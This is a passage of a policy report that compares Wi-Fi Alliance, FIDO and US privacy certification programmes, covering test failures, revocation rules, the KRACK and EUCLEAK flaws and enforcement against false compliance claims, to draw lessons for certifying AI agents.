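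Confidentiality is the hardest rule to settle. A successful attack may work on agents that customers are already using, so developers need time to fix the weakness before anyone describes it in public. But terms like SNIA's would also stop participants from warning customers for a year, and a report like ETSI's would not show which agent had failed. A workable compromise might be to keep the method of attack private but publish the kinds of attack tried on each product version, with the number of attempts and successes.

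Many developers would probably stay away from an event that published their failures, or would send a specially hardened version of their agent. The organiser could get the ordinary version by buying it as a customer. Getting developers to attend is harder without outside pressure, such as large buyers who insist on it or a rule like the FIDO Alliance's, which makes interoperability testing a condition of certification.

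## Wi-Fi: authorised laboratories and a licensed mark

Wi-Fi products follow IEEE 802.11, a family of wireless network standards from the engineers' association IEEE. A household may connect one router to phones, laptops and televisions from a dozen manufacturers, who may have interpreted the standards differently. In 1999 the industry set up a non-profit association, now called the Wi-Fi Alliance, which tests products and licenses a certification mark, "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED", for those that pass. The programme opened in March 2000. By June 2021 the Alliance had more than 800 member companies and had completed over 65,000 certifications (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2021).

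A laboratory connects the new product to a fixed set of equipment and checks that they work together. The tests resemble a plugfest, but competitors' engineers do not take part.

The Alliance's members are manufacturers, so it is independent of any single manufacturer but not of manufacturers as a group. In InternetNews' *The Testing Before the Test*, Gerard Goubert, who ran the wireless laboratory at the University of New Hampshire's testing centre, called the Alliance "a marketing entity". Its members have a reason to want strict tests, because they need buyers to trust the mark, but they also want their own products certified quickly and cheaply.

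### One router from start to finish

Under the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020), a member company that wants to certify a new home router applies online and pays an authorised laboratory of its choice. These laboratories are independent businesses whose staff the Alliance has trained.

It then sends the laboratory two samples of the router with all the relevant software. The company's engineers may watch the tests, but they can't change anything once testing begins. Frank Hanzlik, the Alliance's managing director, told InternetNews that laboratories used to let companies make small modifications to help them pass.

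The router has to work with every device in the laboratory's test set-up. According to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Certification Overview* (2020), the laboratory must test all the Wi-Fi features in the product, and security tests are compulsory. If the router fails, the company can fix it and try again as often as it likes, usually for another fee. In the Alliance's sample timeline, which allows for one failure, the company contacts the laboratory on January 6, spends ten working days in February fixing faults, and gets its certificate on February 27.

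Before issuing the certificate, the Alliance's staff check the test results, the product's details and the company's membership. The company may then use the mark under a licence agreement if it lets the Alliance list the product in a public database.

Buyers can see that the router passed, but the itemised test report is confidential. OpenID suppliers, by contrast, publish their logs. The laboratory must, however, notify the Alliance of every result, including failures. A programme for AI agents could copy this rule to stop developers from hiding failed attempts.

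Certification lasts for the life of the product. The company must report new software versions and send the router back for testing after any material change. The Alliance may collect the tested samples for an audit, but its overview of the process contains no schedule for checking routers bought from shops.

### How many products fail

InternetNews reported the Wi-Fi Alliance as saying that 25 to 30% of products failed their first round of tests. The article is undated but probably from 2004, since tests for the WPA2 security method were still to come. In March 2020, the Alliance wrote that half of all products needed a second round. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the tests had grown a good deal in between.

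These failures are surprising because the companies had strong reasons to get their products right before testing. Around 2004, membership cost $25,000 a year and testing started at about $5,000 per product. If a product failed, the company had to pay for testing again. By 2020, members could also buy the laboratories' test equipment and get the software for free.

Untested claims of conformance are therefore probably wrong quite often, even when the supplier believes them. But the failure rates don't show how serious the faults were, and a product could fail because of one small error that few customers would notice. The rates are also weak evidence of how often suppliers lie, since a company that knows its product is faulty has no obvious reason to pay a laboratory to confirm it.

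### Inherited results and self-testing

A manufacturer that sells the same Wi-Fi hardware in twenty models of television can test one model and apply for a derivative certification for each of the others. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Derivative Certifications Overview* (2020) requires the new product to have the same chips, antenna, operating system, driver and built-in software as the tested one. The two products may come from different companies if both are members of the Alliance, so a shop can put its own brand on another firm's router.

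In 2020, the Alliance charged most types of member $600 for each derivative certification and asked them to allow two business days for the review. The full laboratory route costs about $5,000 per product plus the laboratory's own fees, according to STMicroelectronics' *Wi-Fi WFA Certification description*. Members on the cheaper "Implementer" plans saved less, because they paid $4,000 for each derivative. The derivative route was still in use in September 2025, when the chip maker NXP updated its customer guide, *Wi-Fi Alliance Derivative Certification Process* (2025).

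No laboratory examines the new product, though. The manufacturer describes how it differs from the tested one, and the Alliance's staff review the description. If the manufacturer has switched to a cheaper antenna without declaring it, the staff won't learn that from the paperwork. The Alliance does forbid companies from basing one derivative on another, so every product is at most one step from one that a laboratory tested. This keeps small undeclared differences from building up from copy to copy.

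Inheriting test results would be riskier for AI agents than for Wi-Fi devices. The Alliance can list the few components that affect a radio connection and forbid changes to them. Many companies build agents on the same underlying model and might want to inherit its test results, but each company adds its own instructions and tools, which affect almost everything the agent does.

In June 2021 the Alliance added a route called QuickTrack for products that fall between an exact copy and a new design. A chip or module supplier first puts its product through the full set of tests, and the Alliance designates it a "Qualified Solution". Other companies can then build it into their own products and test the result in their own laboratories with the Alliance's software. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *QuickTrack Qualified Solution Policy* (2022) allows this even if they have changed the antenna, other radio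 components, the operating system or the physical interface. Changes to the driver or built-in software may require the full tests.

The Alliance verifies the results of these tests, but it doesn't watch the company run them. As with OpenID, a dishonest company could test one version and sell another. Some chip suppliers may also run the full tests in their own laboratories, once the Alliance has accredited them. A product can therefore be sold with the Wi-Fi CERTIFIED mark even though no outside laboratory has tested its chip or the finished device.

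The Alliance partly makes up for this with heavier sanctions. If a chip supplier's application proves materially inaccurate, the Alliance must revoke the Qualified Solution and the certifications of products based on it. Dozens of customers could thus lose their certificates because of a false statement about one chip, and they would be unlikely to buy from that supplier again. This raises L, the supplier's loss if it is caught, well above the price of its own certificate.

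### What the mark's owner can enforce

Companies may sell wireless products without certifying them. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Brand Style Guide* (2023) lets anyone put "Wi-Fi", "Wi-Fi 7" and a free Wi-Fi logo on an uncertified product, as long as they don't imply certification. Only certified products may carry "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED 7" or phrases such as "Wi-Fi compliant" and "complies with the Wi-Fi standard". The Alliance is stricter about such phrases than the OpenID Foundation, which allows untested claims of compliance.

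A shopper could easily miss the difference between "Wi-Fi 7" and "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED 7". Well-known brands have sold uncertified products too. eWeek's *WiFi Interoperability Can't Be Assumed* listed several popular devices of the time, including the iPad, the iPhone 4 and Motorola's Droid X, and reported that most but not all were certified.

A missing mark doesn't prove that a product failed, because a company that leaves the Alliance must stop using the mark even if its products haven't changed.

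The Alliance made its best-known threats to revoke certification in 2004, in response to a dispute between two chip makers. Atheros's "turbo mode" let its own products exchange data with each other at up to 108 megabits per second. Broadcom claimed that it flooded the network with traffic and stopped other companies' devices from working properly. That July, the Alliance announced that it might withhold or revoke certification if such an extension significantly affected other certified equipment. Dave Borison, a product manager at Atheros, told Hachman (2004), in *Wi-Fi Group Cracks Down on Incompatible Extensions*, that he wasn't aware of any process for removing certification and that, as far as he knew, no customer had complained.

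That October, some products claimed to support 802.11n, a faster version of the standard that IEEE had not finished. RCR Wireless News' *Wi-Fi Alliances gets tough on pre-standard 802.11n products* (2004) reported that the Alliance said it would revoke the certification of any such product "proven to adversely impact" other certified products. Techdirt's *WiFi Alliance Discovers A Backbone A Bit Too Late* (2004) argued that the threat came too late and that having to make it publicly showed how weak the Alliance had become.

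Both threats were meant to prevent harm to other companies' products. A manufacturer could have sold a "pre-n" router that would never work with the finished standard and kept its certificate, as long as the router didn't interfere with other products nearby. Its customers would have been disappointed, but they had no company like Broadcom to complain on their behalf.

The Alliance's published rules and the press reports on the 2004 threats mention no product that lost its certification and no lawsuit over misuse of the mark. The threats may have been enough to secure compliance, or the Alliance may have settled such cases privately. A product's absence from the Alliance's public database doesn't show that it lost its certification, because the Alliance also removes products at the manufacturer's request once they are no longer on sale.

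### KRACK: a weakness that the tests missed

In October 2017 the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef disclosed KRACK, a "key reinstallation attack" on WPA2, the encryption method that protected most Wi-Fi networks. It worked against nearly every Wi-Fi device then in use, including devices with the Wi-Fi CERTIFIED mark.

When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a new encryption key. After the third message, the phone installs the key and starts counting the data packets it sends. It combines the count with the key to encrypt each packet differently.

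If the router gets no answer to the third message, it sends the message again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and restarts the count, so it scrambles its next packets in the same way as earlier ones. An attacker within range can cause this by blocking the phone's answer. If the attacker knows or can guess what one packet contains, he can work out the contents of another scrambled the same way. Some Android and Linux devices were even easier to attack, because they replaced the real key with one of all zeros.

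The weakness was in the standard, as with the OpenID flaw of 2025, so a product that followed WPA2 correctly was likely to have it. Cryptographers had proved in 2005 that the exchange of messages was secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef's (2017) slides for a Wi-Fi Alliance meeting, explains that the proof showed an attacker can't learn the key. KRACK doesn't reveal the key, so it doesn't contradict the proof. The proof and the certificates were both true, but users took them to cover more than they did.

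The Wi-Fi Alliance responded by requiring its laboratories to test for the weakness and giving members a tool to detect it. It also urged manufacturers to send out software updates, and said there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack maliciously. It did not announce any retesting of products that already had the mark.

The Wi-Fi Alliance assured users that devices updated with the repair would still work with devices that had not been updated. This spared users a lot of trouble, but it also made unrepaired products harder to find. A phone without the update would still connect normally, so its owner would have no reason to suspect a problem and competitors would have little to complain about.

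The Alliance took longer to introduce new requirements. It launched WPA3, the successor to WPA2, in 2018, but iTnews' *Wi-fi certification program dials down security requirements* reported that only one of WPA3's four main new security features was compulsory. The Alliance required WPA3 support for certification from July 2020, almost three years after KRACK became public.

### Netgear sues ASUS over a compliance claim

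Wi-Fi routers sold in the United States must also meet Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, which limit the power of their radio signals to prevent interference. These limits are separate from the Wi-Fi Alliance's tests. Before selling a router, a manufacturer must have it tested and then authorised on the basis of the results. A company can gain by breaking the limits, because a stronger signal covers more of a house.

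In July 2013 the router maker Netgear sued its competitor ASUS for false advertising. Netgear alleged that two ASUS routers produced far more power than ASUS had reported to the FCC, and that ASUS had still advertised them as compliant. It argued that either the original test results were false or ASUS had changed the routers after the tests. Netgear also said it had lost sales because some people had praised the ASUS routers as more powerful than its own.

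ASUS asked the court to dismiss the case. Private companies can't sue to enforce FCC rules, and ASUS argued that Netgear was trying to do so indirectly. It relied partly on an earlier case in which a court had refused to decide whether a surgical laser had regulatory approval, because the regulator hadn't said that approval was missing.

In *Netgear, Inc. v. Asustek Computer, Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2013), Judge Susan Illston let Netgear's case continue. Netgear could win by proving that ASUS had submitted false test results or altered its routers afterwards. The court could decide either point without interpreting an unclear rule or overruling the FCC's experts. The judge also cited a case about an animal-drug maker's advertising, in which another court had distinguished between whether a regulator has approved a product, which courts can answer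 from the record, and whether it should approve it, which needs the regulator's expertise.

At this stage the judge had to assume that Netgear's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that ASUS had done anything wrong. Netgear would still have had to prove that the false claims cost it sales. In a blog post on the case, Tushnet noticed how vaguely Netgear had described the people who praised the ASUS routers. The companies settled in August 2014 on undisclosed terms, according to CIO's *Yes, Asus cheated*.

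The FCC reached its own settlement with ASUS that month. According to the FCC's *ASUSTeK Computer Inc* (2014), the agency's investigation of the routers began with a complaint on July 18, 2013, five days before Netgear sued. The complaint included measurements from an independent laboratory. The FCC did not name the complainant, but it was probably Netgear, which told the court it had given the FCC some of its evidence.

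ASUS then hired its own laboratory, which found that several products had been changed without authorisation. ASUS admitted that some of them exceeded the power limits, paid a $240,000 fine and agreed to more than three years of extra compliance measures. These admissions fit Netgear's theory that ASUS had altered the routers after testing, but they don't show that the original test results were false.

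The same settlement covered an ASUS tablet that had exceeded a limit on the radio energy that a user's body absorbs. An accredited laboratory had passed the tablet and an accredited certifier had reviewed the results, but it failed the FCC's own test. ASUS blamed the difference on how hard the tester pressed the tablet against a pad that imitates human tissue. Two competent laboratories can disagree even on a physical measurement if the procedure leaves a detail like this unspecified, and a safety test for an AI agent leaves many more details unspecified.

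The fine was probably too small to deter a large company on its own. If ASUS made $10 of profit on each router, 24,000 extra sales from the stronger signal would have covered it. The damage to the company's reputation was also limited at first. CIO reported that hardly anyone noticed either settlement until Netgear pointed a journalist to the FCC settlement the following year.

In 2024 the FCC proposed another fine for ASUS, of $367,436, for altering a router and a Wi-Fi adapter after approval. An independent laboratory had found the router operating at nearly eight times its authorised power, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Proposes Stiff Penalty for Modification of a Previously Authorized Product*. The FCC said that companies that avoid its authorisation process may have lower costs than their honest competitors, as Inside Towers' *FCC Thinks its Fines for Marketing Non-Compliant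 RF Products Are Too Low* reported.

Competitors can catch this kind of falsehood without a plugfest by buying the product in a shop and testing it. Developers of AI agents could do the same with one another's products, where the terms of service allow it. Judge Illston's reasoning suggests that such a case would be easier to bring if the developer had made a precise claim that a court could check against the records, for example that version 3.2 of its agent passed a named test on a given date. If the developer had only called its agent "safe", the court might first have to decide what safety requires.

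Competitors also have a motive to make false accusations. In November 2025 the router maker TP-Link sued Netgear, alleging that Netgear had planted false stories with journalists and influencers about Chinese infiltration of TP-Link's technology. TP-Link said the stories threatened more than $1 billion in sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Netgear Accused by Rival of China Smear to Fan Security Fear* (2025). The complaint about ASUS was easier to trust because it included measurements that ASUS's own laboratory could repeat.

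## FIDO: security levels, laboratories and withdrawal of approval

A FIDO authenticator is a device or program that lets a person log in without relying on a password alone. The best-known kind is the security key, a small device that plugs into a USB port or connects wirelessly to a phone. When its owner registers it with a website, the authenticator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. At each later login, the website sends a challenge, the authenticator signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key.

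The relying party, which is the website or an employer that runs a login system for its staff, has to trust that nobody can copy the private key out of a device it has never seen. An authenticator that leaks private keys still logs its owner in normally, so neither a conformance test nor a plugfest is likely to expose the fault. The FIDO Alliance, the industry association that writes the standards, therefore adds a security evaluation.

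### The route to a certificate

According to the FIDO Alliance's *Functional Certification*, the maker of a new security key first signs a non-disclosure agreement. The maker then runs the Alliance's test tools on its own product, much as an OpenID supplier does. Next, the maker tests the product's interoperability with other companies' products, either at a supervised plugfest or by appointment.

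A company that implements a new specification before its competitors may have nobody to test with. The FIDO Alliance's *Functional Certification Program Policy* (2018) let such a company call itself a "First Implementer", but not "FIDO Certified", once it had passed the test tools. The company had to give up the label when enough products existed for a full test. A new safety standard for AI agents could use a similar label for developers whose agents nobody else had tested.

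After these tests, the authenticator goes through the security evaluation, which the Alliance has required since 2017. The vendor then submits the evaluation report and pays a fee, and the Alliance's staff normally decide within 30 days.

### Who judges each level

The current policy of the FIDO Alliance (2025), dated October, has five security levels in use. A sixth, Level 2+, is in the policy but not yet in use because the Alliance hasn't agreed which attacks it should cover.

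| Level | Who evaluates | Method | What the certificate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FIDO Alliance staff | Review of the vendor's questionnaire | The product has the required basic defences |
| 1+ | Accredited laboratory | Penetration test | Software resists large-scale software attacks, even on a device whose operating system an attacker controls |
| 2 | Accredited laboratory | Review of documents | The product resists large-scale software attacks and keeps its secrets in an approved, restricted environment |
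| 3 | Accredited laboratory | Penetration test | The product resists a skilled amateur who attacks its circuit board |
| 3+ | Accredited laboratory | Penetration test | The product resists a trained professional who opens the chip |

In a penetration test, the laboratory tries to break into the product as an attacker would. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Security Levels*, the interoperability test at Level 1 covers some of the requirements, and the vendor explains in the questionnaire how its product meets the rest. An outside body makes the decision, mostly on evidence from the vendor.

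Scrutiny generally increases with the strength of the claim, but not at every level. At Level 2, the laboratory only reviews the documents, though a buyer might assume that it has attacked the product. Levels 3 and 3+ also build on other certification schemes, which evaluate components such as the chip. The main one is Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products.

The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. The Alliance limits the resulting conflict of interest by accrediting the laboratories and having its own staff approve each report. The laboratory sends its report to the Alliance as well as to the vendor, so the vendor can't hide an unfavourable one.

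A vendor that changes anything inside a certified product's "authenticator boundary" can't go on calling the product certified until the Alliance has reviewed the change. The vendor describes the change in a report, and the Alliance's staff classify the change as non-interfering, minor or major. For a minor change to a product certified above Level 1, the laboratory tests only what is new. A major change requires a new certificate, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results.

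For an AI agent, replacing the underlying model would surely count as a major change. The weakness of the FIDO system is that the vendor draws the boundary and reports its own changes, and the policy does not provide for routinely buying products from shops and retesting them.

### From a reported flaw to revocation

Suppose a company sells a Level 1 security key, and a researcher finds a way to copy its private keys. A competent engineer could carry out the attack within a week, using public information, ordinary equipment and fairly easy access to the device.

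The FIDO Alliance's staff and its accredited laboratories score the flaw by how hard it is to exploit. The week counts for 1 point, the engineer's skill for 3 and the easy access for 1. Public information and ordinary equipment add nothing. The total is 5, which falls in the 0 to 9 range for "Basic" attack potential, the category for flaws that are easiest to exploit. If software for the attack is already circulating, the staff must finish scoring the flaw within eight business days of learning of it.

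They then notify the company, and the following deadlines run from the date of the notice:

- The company must reply within 5 business days. If it doesn't, the Alliance suspends the certificate, and it revokes the certificate at 185 days if there is still no reply.
- The company must start corrective action within 90 days, or the Alliance suspends the certificate.
- If the company has still done nothing at 270 days, the Alliance revokes the certificate, and the product can never regain it.

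To start corrective action, the company can apply to certify a repaired version, ask the Alliance to revoke the certificate, or dispute the score. Filing the form is enough to meet the deadline. A company that applies to certify a repair must also say when it will release the repair, but the Alliance says it "will not monitor or enforce" these plans. A company could therefore file on day 89, keep its certificate and go on selling the flawed key while the application is pending.

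A vendor's duty to act depends on the level at which its product is certified. If the same attack took two months instead of a week, it would score 11, or "Enhanced-Basic". A Level 1 vendor would then have to reply but not repair anything, while a Level 2 vendor would have to start corrective action within 150 days. The policy also sets deadlines of up to 365 days for harder attacks on products certified at Levels 3 and 3+, but a note limits the process to Levels 1 and 2 for now.

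Ninety days would be too long for many flaws in AI agents. A criminal who makes a forged invoice that fools the purchasing agent can email it to every customer the same afternoon, whereas copying a private key may require physical access to each device. A developer that runs its agent on its own servers can also repair it for all customers at once. So a programme for agents could set deadlines in days and require a finished repair, not just an application.

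The public may never hear about a flaw that the vendor deals with in time. The security staff are not allowed to name the affected company or product to anyone else, including the Alliance's other staff and its members. They need the vendor's approval even to describe the flaw anonymously. This confidentiality encourages researchers and vendors to report problems early, but relying parties may keep trusting a product that the Alliance knows is flawed.

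### Penalties for false statements and misuse of the mark

The Alliance can revoke a certificate for a false statement on any of its forms or for an unreported change to the product. But the vendor normally gets 30 to 180 days to resolve the problem, and keeps its certificate if the Alliance's staff are satisfied. A vendor caught in a false statement may therefore lose only the time it takes to correct it.

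The Alliance's board can impose heavier penalties for falsified documents, including expulsion and the loss of other certificates. The certification policy sets no fines. The board includes at least one maker of security keys, the Chinese company FEITIAN, so a vendor's competitors may help judge its case.

The Alliance checks use of its certification mark more actively than the OpenID Foundation, whose policy sets no schedule for audits. Every month, Alliance staff search the web for the mark and the term "FIDO Certified", and check that each product they find has the certificate it claims. They refer violations to the board. The public can report misuse on a form, with a photograph and a web address attached.

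A monthly search takes little effort and should catch many sellers that display the mark without a certificate. It can't catch a seller that changed its product after certification, because the staff look at the advertising and not at the device.

The FIDO Alliance accepts no liability for successful attacks on certified authenticators at any level, and it refuses to sign contracts with relying parties that would make it responsible. Relying parties therefore can't recover their losses from the Alliance, although a careless approval can damage its reputation.

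### Status that a login system can check

The Alliance publishes the FIDO Metadata Service, a digitally signed file that describes authenticator models and gives their certification status. When an employee registers a new security key at work, the key can send a signed statement, or attestation, that identifies its model. The employer's login system looks up the model in the file and accepts or refuses the key. An employer could, for instance, accept only keys certified at Level 2 or above.

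Microsoft uses the service to determine which security keys are compatible with Windows, its Edge browser and online Microsoft accounts. Losing approval could therefore stop new registrations of a key at many organisations, even if nobody there knows about the withdrawal. This makes L, the vendor's loss if it is caught, larger and more immediate.

Yubico's *Enum Class AuthenticatorStatus*, part of the security-key maker's documentation for software developers, defines 16 status codes. They include:

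- SELF_ASSERTION_SUBMITTED: the vendor has sent the Alliance a completed self-certification checklist.
- FIDO_CERTIFIED_L1, with similar codes for the other levels: the product has passed at that level.
- USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE: someone who has the device in hand can extract private keys from it.
- REVOKED: the Alliance has decided that nobody should trust the product, and relying parties should refuse new registrations.

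A login system can therefore treat a vendor's own declaration differently from a certificate. Software that follows a rule about status codes won't confuse the two, as shoppers may confuse "Wi-Fi 7" with "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED 7". In a draft of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Metadata Requirements* (2026), a product's status is "not FIDO Certified" until it earns a certificate.

Yubico's list has no code for suspension. The Alliance says in its policy that it will update the file whenever a certificate changes state, so it may use another code, but a relying party could have trouble telling that a certificate is suspended. In the earlier example, the suspension would last from day 90 to day 270.

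Updates can also arrive late. HCL Software's *Passkey Authenticator Metadata* says the metadata file generally changes on the first day of each month, and the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2025) lets each relying party decide how often to check it. An authenticator sends its attestation only at registration, so a relying party that wants to know about later problems must record the model of every key and keep checking the metadata. Duboucher (2022) made this point to other developers on a FIDO forum, in *MDS Validations during Authentication*, and expected relying parties to check about once a day.

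The FIDO Alliance describes the file as the complete registry of all certified devices, but its certification policy makes submission optional. A vendor can keep a certification secret as long as it doesn't use the mark. The service has also had technical gaps, and could not list products under the October 2025 policy until August 2026, according to the FIDO Alliance (2026).

Open Source Security (2025) complained that the service regularly fails to provide reliable information. William, a developer, wrote a program that reads the file strictly according to the specification, and it often found errors. He blamed the Alliance for changing the specification without updating the data to match.

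The Alliance's certification policy and its 2026 log of changes to the service list no product whose certificate the Alliance has suspended or revoked, but they don't establish whether it has ever done so. The policy requires staff to report only the total numbers of disputes and violations of the mark to the Alliance's members or board, and doesn't require them to report suspensions or revocations. Outsiders can at least search the metadata for revoked products, which they can't do with OpenID's register because it keeps no record of certifications that have been removed.

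With a similar file for AI agents, a payment service could automatically refuse orders from any agent version that had lost its certificate. But the service would need proof of which version it was dealing with. A security key proves its model with a secret stored inside it, whereas an agent on its developer's servers can report whatever version number the developer chooses.

### EUCLEAK: a flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

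In September 2024, the security firm NinjaLab published a way to copy the private keys from many YubiKeys, the security keys made by Yubico. The fault was in software that Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied with its security chips. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) estimated that the fault had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, the chips and the faulty software passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest grades of resistance to attack.

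The attack exploits the way the chip signs a challenge. For each signature, the chip picks a secret number k, which it must never reveal or reuse. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. Anyone who knows k can calculate the private key, d, as follows:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

Here h is a digest of the signed message, N is a fixed public number, and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N.

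To produce s, the chip has to calculate the inverse of k. Infineon's software did this by repeated division, and the time each step took depended on the numbers involved. The software first multiplied k by a random number, but that number was too small to hide k completely. Roche held a probe near the chip, recorded its electromagnetic signals and used the timing of the steps to work out k.

An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened security key, about €10,000 of equipment and up to a day of computing, plus the user's password if the website asks for one. The attacker must then repackage the key and return it before its owner notices. Roche advised people to keep using the affected keys because they still protect against phishing, a far more common threat.

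The laboratories were well placed to find the fault. Common Criteria evaluators can read the source code, whereas Roche had to infer how the software worked from its signals. He also noticed early on that the time the calculation took varied, which surprised him for such a sensitive operation.

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the fault, the chance that all of them would miss it was only about 1.7% (0.95⁸⁰). But they were probably far from independent, because many covered new versions of the same chips and software, and the laboratories may have shared a blind spot. Roche quotes earlier researchers who considered this method of calculating inverses safe because nobody had published an attack on it. By his account, EUCLEAK was the first published attack.

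Repeated audits of an AI agent could fail in the same way. Ten auditors who all try the same published attacks on the purchasing agent would give its customers little more assurance than one. A programme would learn more if it paid some of them to look for new kinds of attack and rewarded outside researchers who found what the auditors missed.

EUCLEAK is weaker evidence about FIDO's own evaluations, because the 80 evaluations covered Infineon's chips under a different scheme. Token2's *FIDO2 MDS Viewer*, a vendor's guide to the metadata, lists a Yubico security key at Level 2 in an entry dated March 2023, more than a year before Yubico shipped its first unaffected keys. A Level 2 certificate covers large-scale software attacks, and EUCLEAK requires physical access to each device, so the flaw didn't make that certificate false. The flaw would matter more at Level 3, where the Alliance relies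 on Common Criteria certificates for the chip.

### How the vendors and the Alliance responded

NinjaLab told Infineon and Yubico about the flaw on April 19, 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's software with its own, and it began shipping unaffected keys on May 21. It could not repair the keys it had already sold, because it doesn't allow updates to their built-in software. In its *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024), Yubico rated the flaw moderate and announced no general replacement programme. It told customers to keep their keys safe and to deregister any they lost.

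By late July, Infineon had a working repair and offered NinjaLab a chip to check. Roche declined because he couldn't verify the repair without the source code, and left the job to the Common Criteria laboratories. He warned that most chips already in use could not receive the repair. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some other products certified by Germany's federal information security office apparently had the flaw too, and met the criteria again only with updated software. Infineon has since obtained FIDO Level 3+ certificates for a newer platform (Biometric Update, *Infineon gains FIDO Level 3+ certification on Secora ID V2 platform*).

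Roche first demonstrated the attack on a smartcard that FEITIAN had sold. FEITIAN told him that the card was obsolete and that the company's other products used its own software. Roche examined the signals from one newer device and wrote that he could "partially verify this claim". In its *Company Statement on Side-Channel Vulnerability*, FEITIAN told customers that NinjaLab's report confirmed that its products did not have the vulnerability. FEITIAN may well be right about its current products, but its statement was stronger than the evidence in Roche's report of September 3.

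Roche doesn't list the FIDO Alliance in his timeline of whom he contacted, and Yubico doesn't mention any action by the Alliance in its advisory. The Alliance may still have investigated without this becoming public, since its rules would have kept any notice to Yubico confidential.

It isn't clear that the policy would have required Yubico to act. On the Alliance's scale for Levels 1 and 2, an attack that needs an expert (6 points), specialised equipment (4), moderately difficult access (4) and up to a week (1) scores 15. This counts as "Moderate", so neither level would require a repair. If the staff thought that a merely competent engineer with easy access could follow Roche's published method, the score would drop to 9, and Yubico would have had 90 days to start corrective action. If they counted Roche's two years of intermittent research, the score would rise to 33, and Yubico would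 not have had to reply.

The code USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE fits EUCLEAK almost exactly, so the Alliance could have warned relying parties through the metadata. The Level 2 entry in Token2's viewer doesn't settle whether it did. Such a warning would matter because, according to Yubico's advisory, an attacker could also copy the secret that a YubiKey uses to prove its model and build a counterfeit that passes as genuine. A login system that looked up the counterfeit in the metadata would then find a certified product.

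## Privacy programmes: false self-certifications and a seal that was not rechecked

Since 2000, American companies have been able to declare to the US Department of Commerce that they protect Europeans' personal data. The department did not test these declarations. The main sanction for a false one was section 5 of the FTC Act, the deception law under which the OpenID Foundation can also refer offenders. Researchers counted the false claims in one of these programmes, so we can estimate how often a false claim led to a penalty.

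European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries whose privacy protection the EU considers inadequate, and the United States had no general privacy law. Under a compromise called Safe Harbor, a company could receive European data if it published a privacy policy that committed it to seven principles and certified this to the Commerce Department every year. It also had to name an independent body to hear complaints. The department put the company on a public list.

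A German employee whose records went to an American payroll company could read its privacy policy but couldn't see what the company did with her data, so she was relying on its word.

### What a consultancy found in 2008

*The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008) reported a check of the whole list by Galexia, an Australian consultancy where Connolly was a director. Galexia downloaded the list on October 17, 2008, looked for each company's privacy policy, and searched the policies for words such as "dispute" and "complaint". It tested compliance with only one of the seven principles, enforcement and complaints.

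| Entries left after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| On the list | 1,597 |
| Without duplicates and companies that collected no European data | 1,571 |
| With a current certification | 1,109 |
| With no broken or missing policy, and none that failed to mention Safe Harbor | 925 |
| With details of a body that hears complaints | 646 |
| Passing all the basic checks | 348 |

Galexia also found 206 companies that falsely claimed membership on their websites. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year, and the oldest had been false since June 2003. Galexia kept a dated copy of each claim. It worked mainly from the official list, so it would have missed most companies that claimed membership without ever joining.

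The figure of 206 is more reliable than the 348, because anyone could check it by comparing websites with the list, while the 348 depends partly on Connolly's judgement. He excluded 107 companies because their chosen arbitrators charged too much for ordinary consumers, and 151 because readers needed a password or had to contact the company to get its policy. Without those two exclusions, up to 606 companies would have passed, or 55% of current members. Passing showed only that a company's paperwork was in order, because Galexia did not examine how any company handled data.

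Another 24 companies said that the Commerce Department or the EU had certified them, though no official body had assessed their practices. The department had made this mistake easier by issuing a "Safe Harbor Certification Mark". Companies were supposed to put the words "we self-certify compliance with" in front of the mark, but the image did not include them.

### Sixty cases, mostly without fines

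Connolly saw no sign that US authorities had acted against any false claim of membership by the end of 2008. Hunton (2009) reported that the FTC announced settlements with six companies in October 2009. According to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*, all six had once been members but had let their certifications lapse and left the claim on their websites. The law firm noted Galexia's report but did not know what had prompted the FTC to investigate.

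The FTC reached twelve more settlements in early 2014, with companies ranging from internet providers to American football teams (Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions*). The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, largely over US surveillance. The FTC had brought 39 cases under the programme, according to Benton's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges They Falsely Claimed Participation*.

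Its successor, Privacy Shield, began in 2016. WilmerHale's *FTC Steps Up Privacy Shield Enforcement Actions* (2019) counted three cases in 2017, five in 2018 and twelve in 2019, and linked the increase to the European Commission's complaints about weak enforcement. The FTC put the total at 21 in December 2019. The court struck down Privacy Shield too, in 2020, but companies remained liable for what they had said about it. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against the web-hosting company GoDaddy that mainly concerned poor security but also covered false claims of compliance with Privacy Shield.

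Settlements usually included no fine. In the four cases of December 2019, the companies promised not to misrepresent their membership of any privacy or security programme. Two also had to keep protecting the data they had received as members, or return or delete it. A company risked a civil penalty of up to $42,530 per violation only if it later broke the order. For a first false claim, a company therefore paid legal fees and received some bad publicity.

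The current programme, the Data Privacy Framework, started in July 2023. A year later it had more than 2,800 members, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). The Commerce Department had rejected 33 applications but referred no company to the FTC. The FTC had issued no decisions under the framework, though it was investigating several members.

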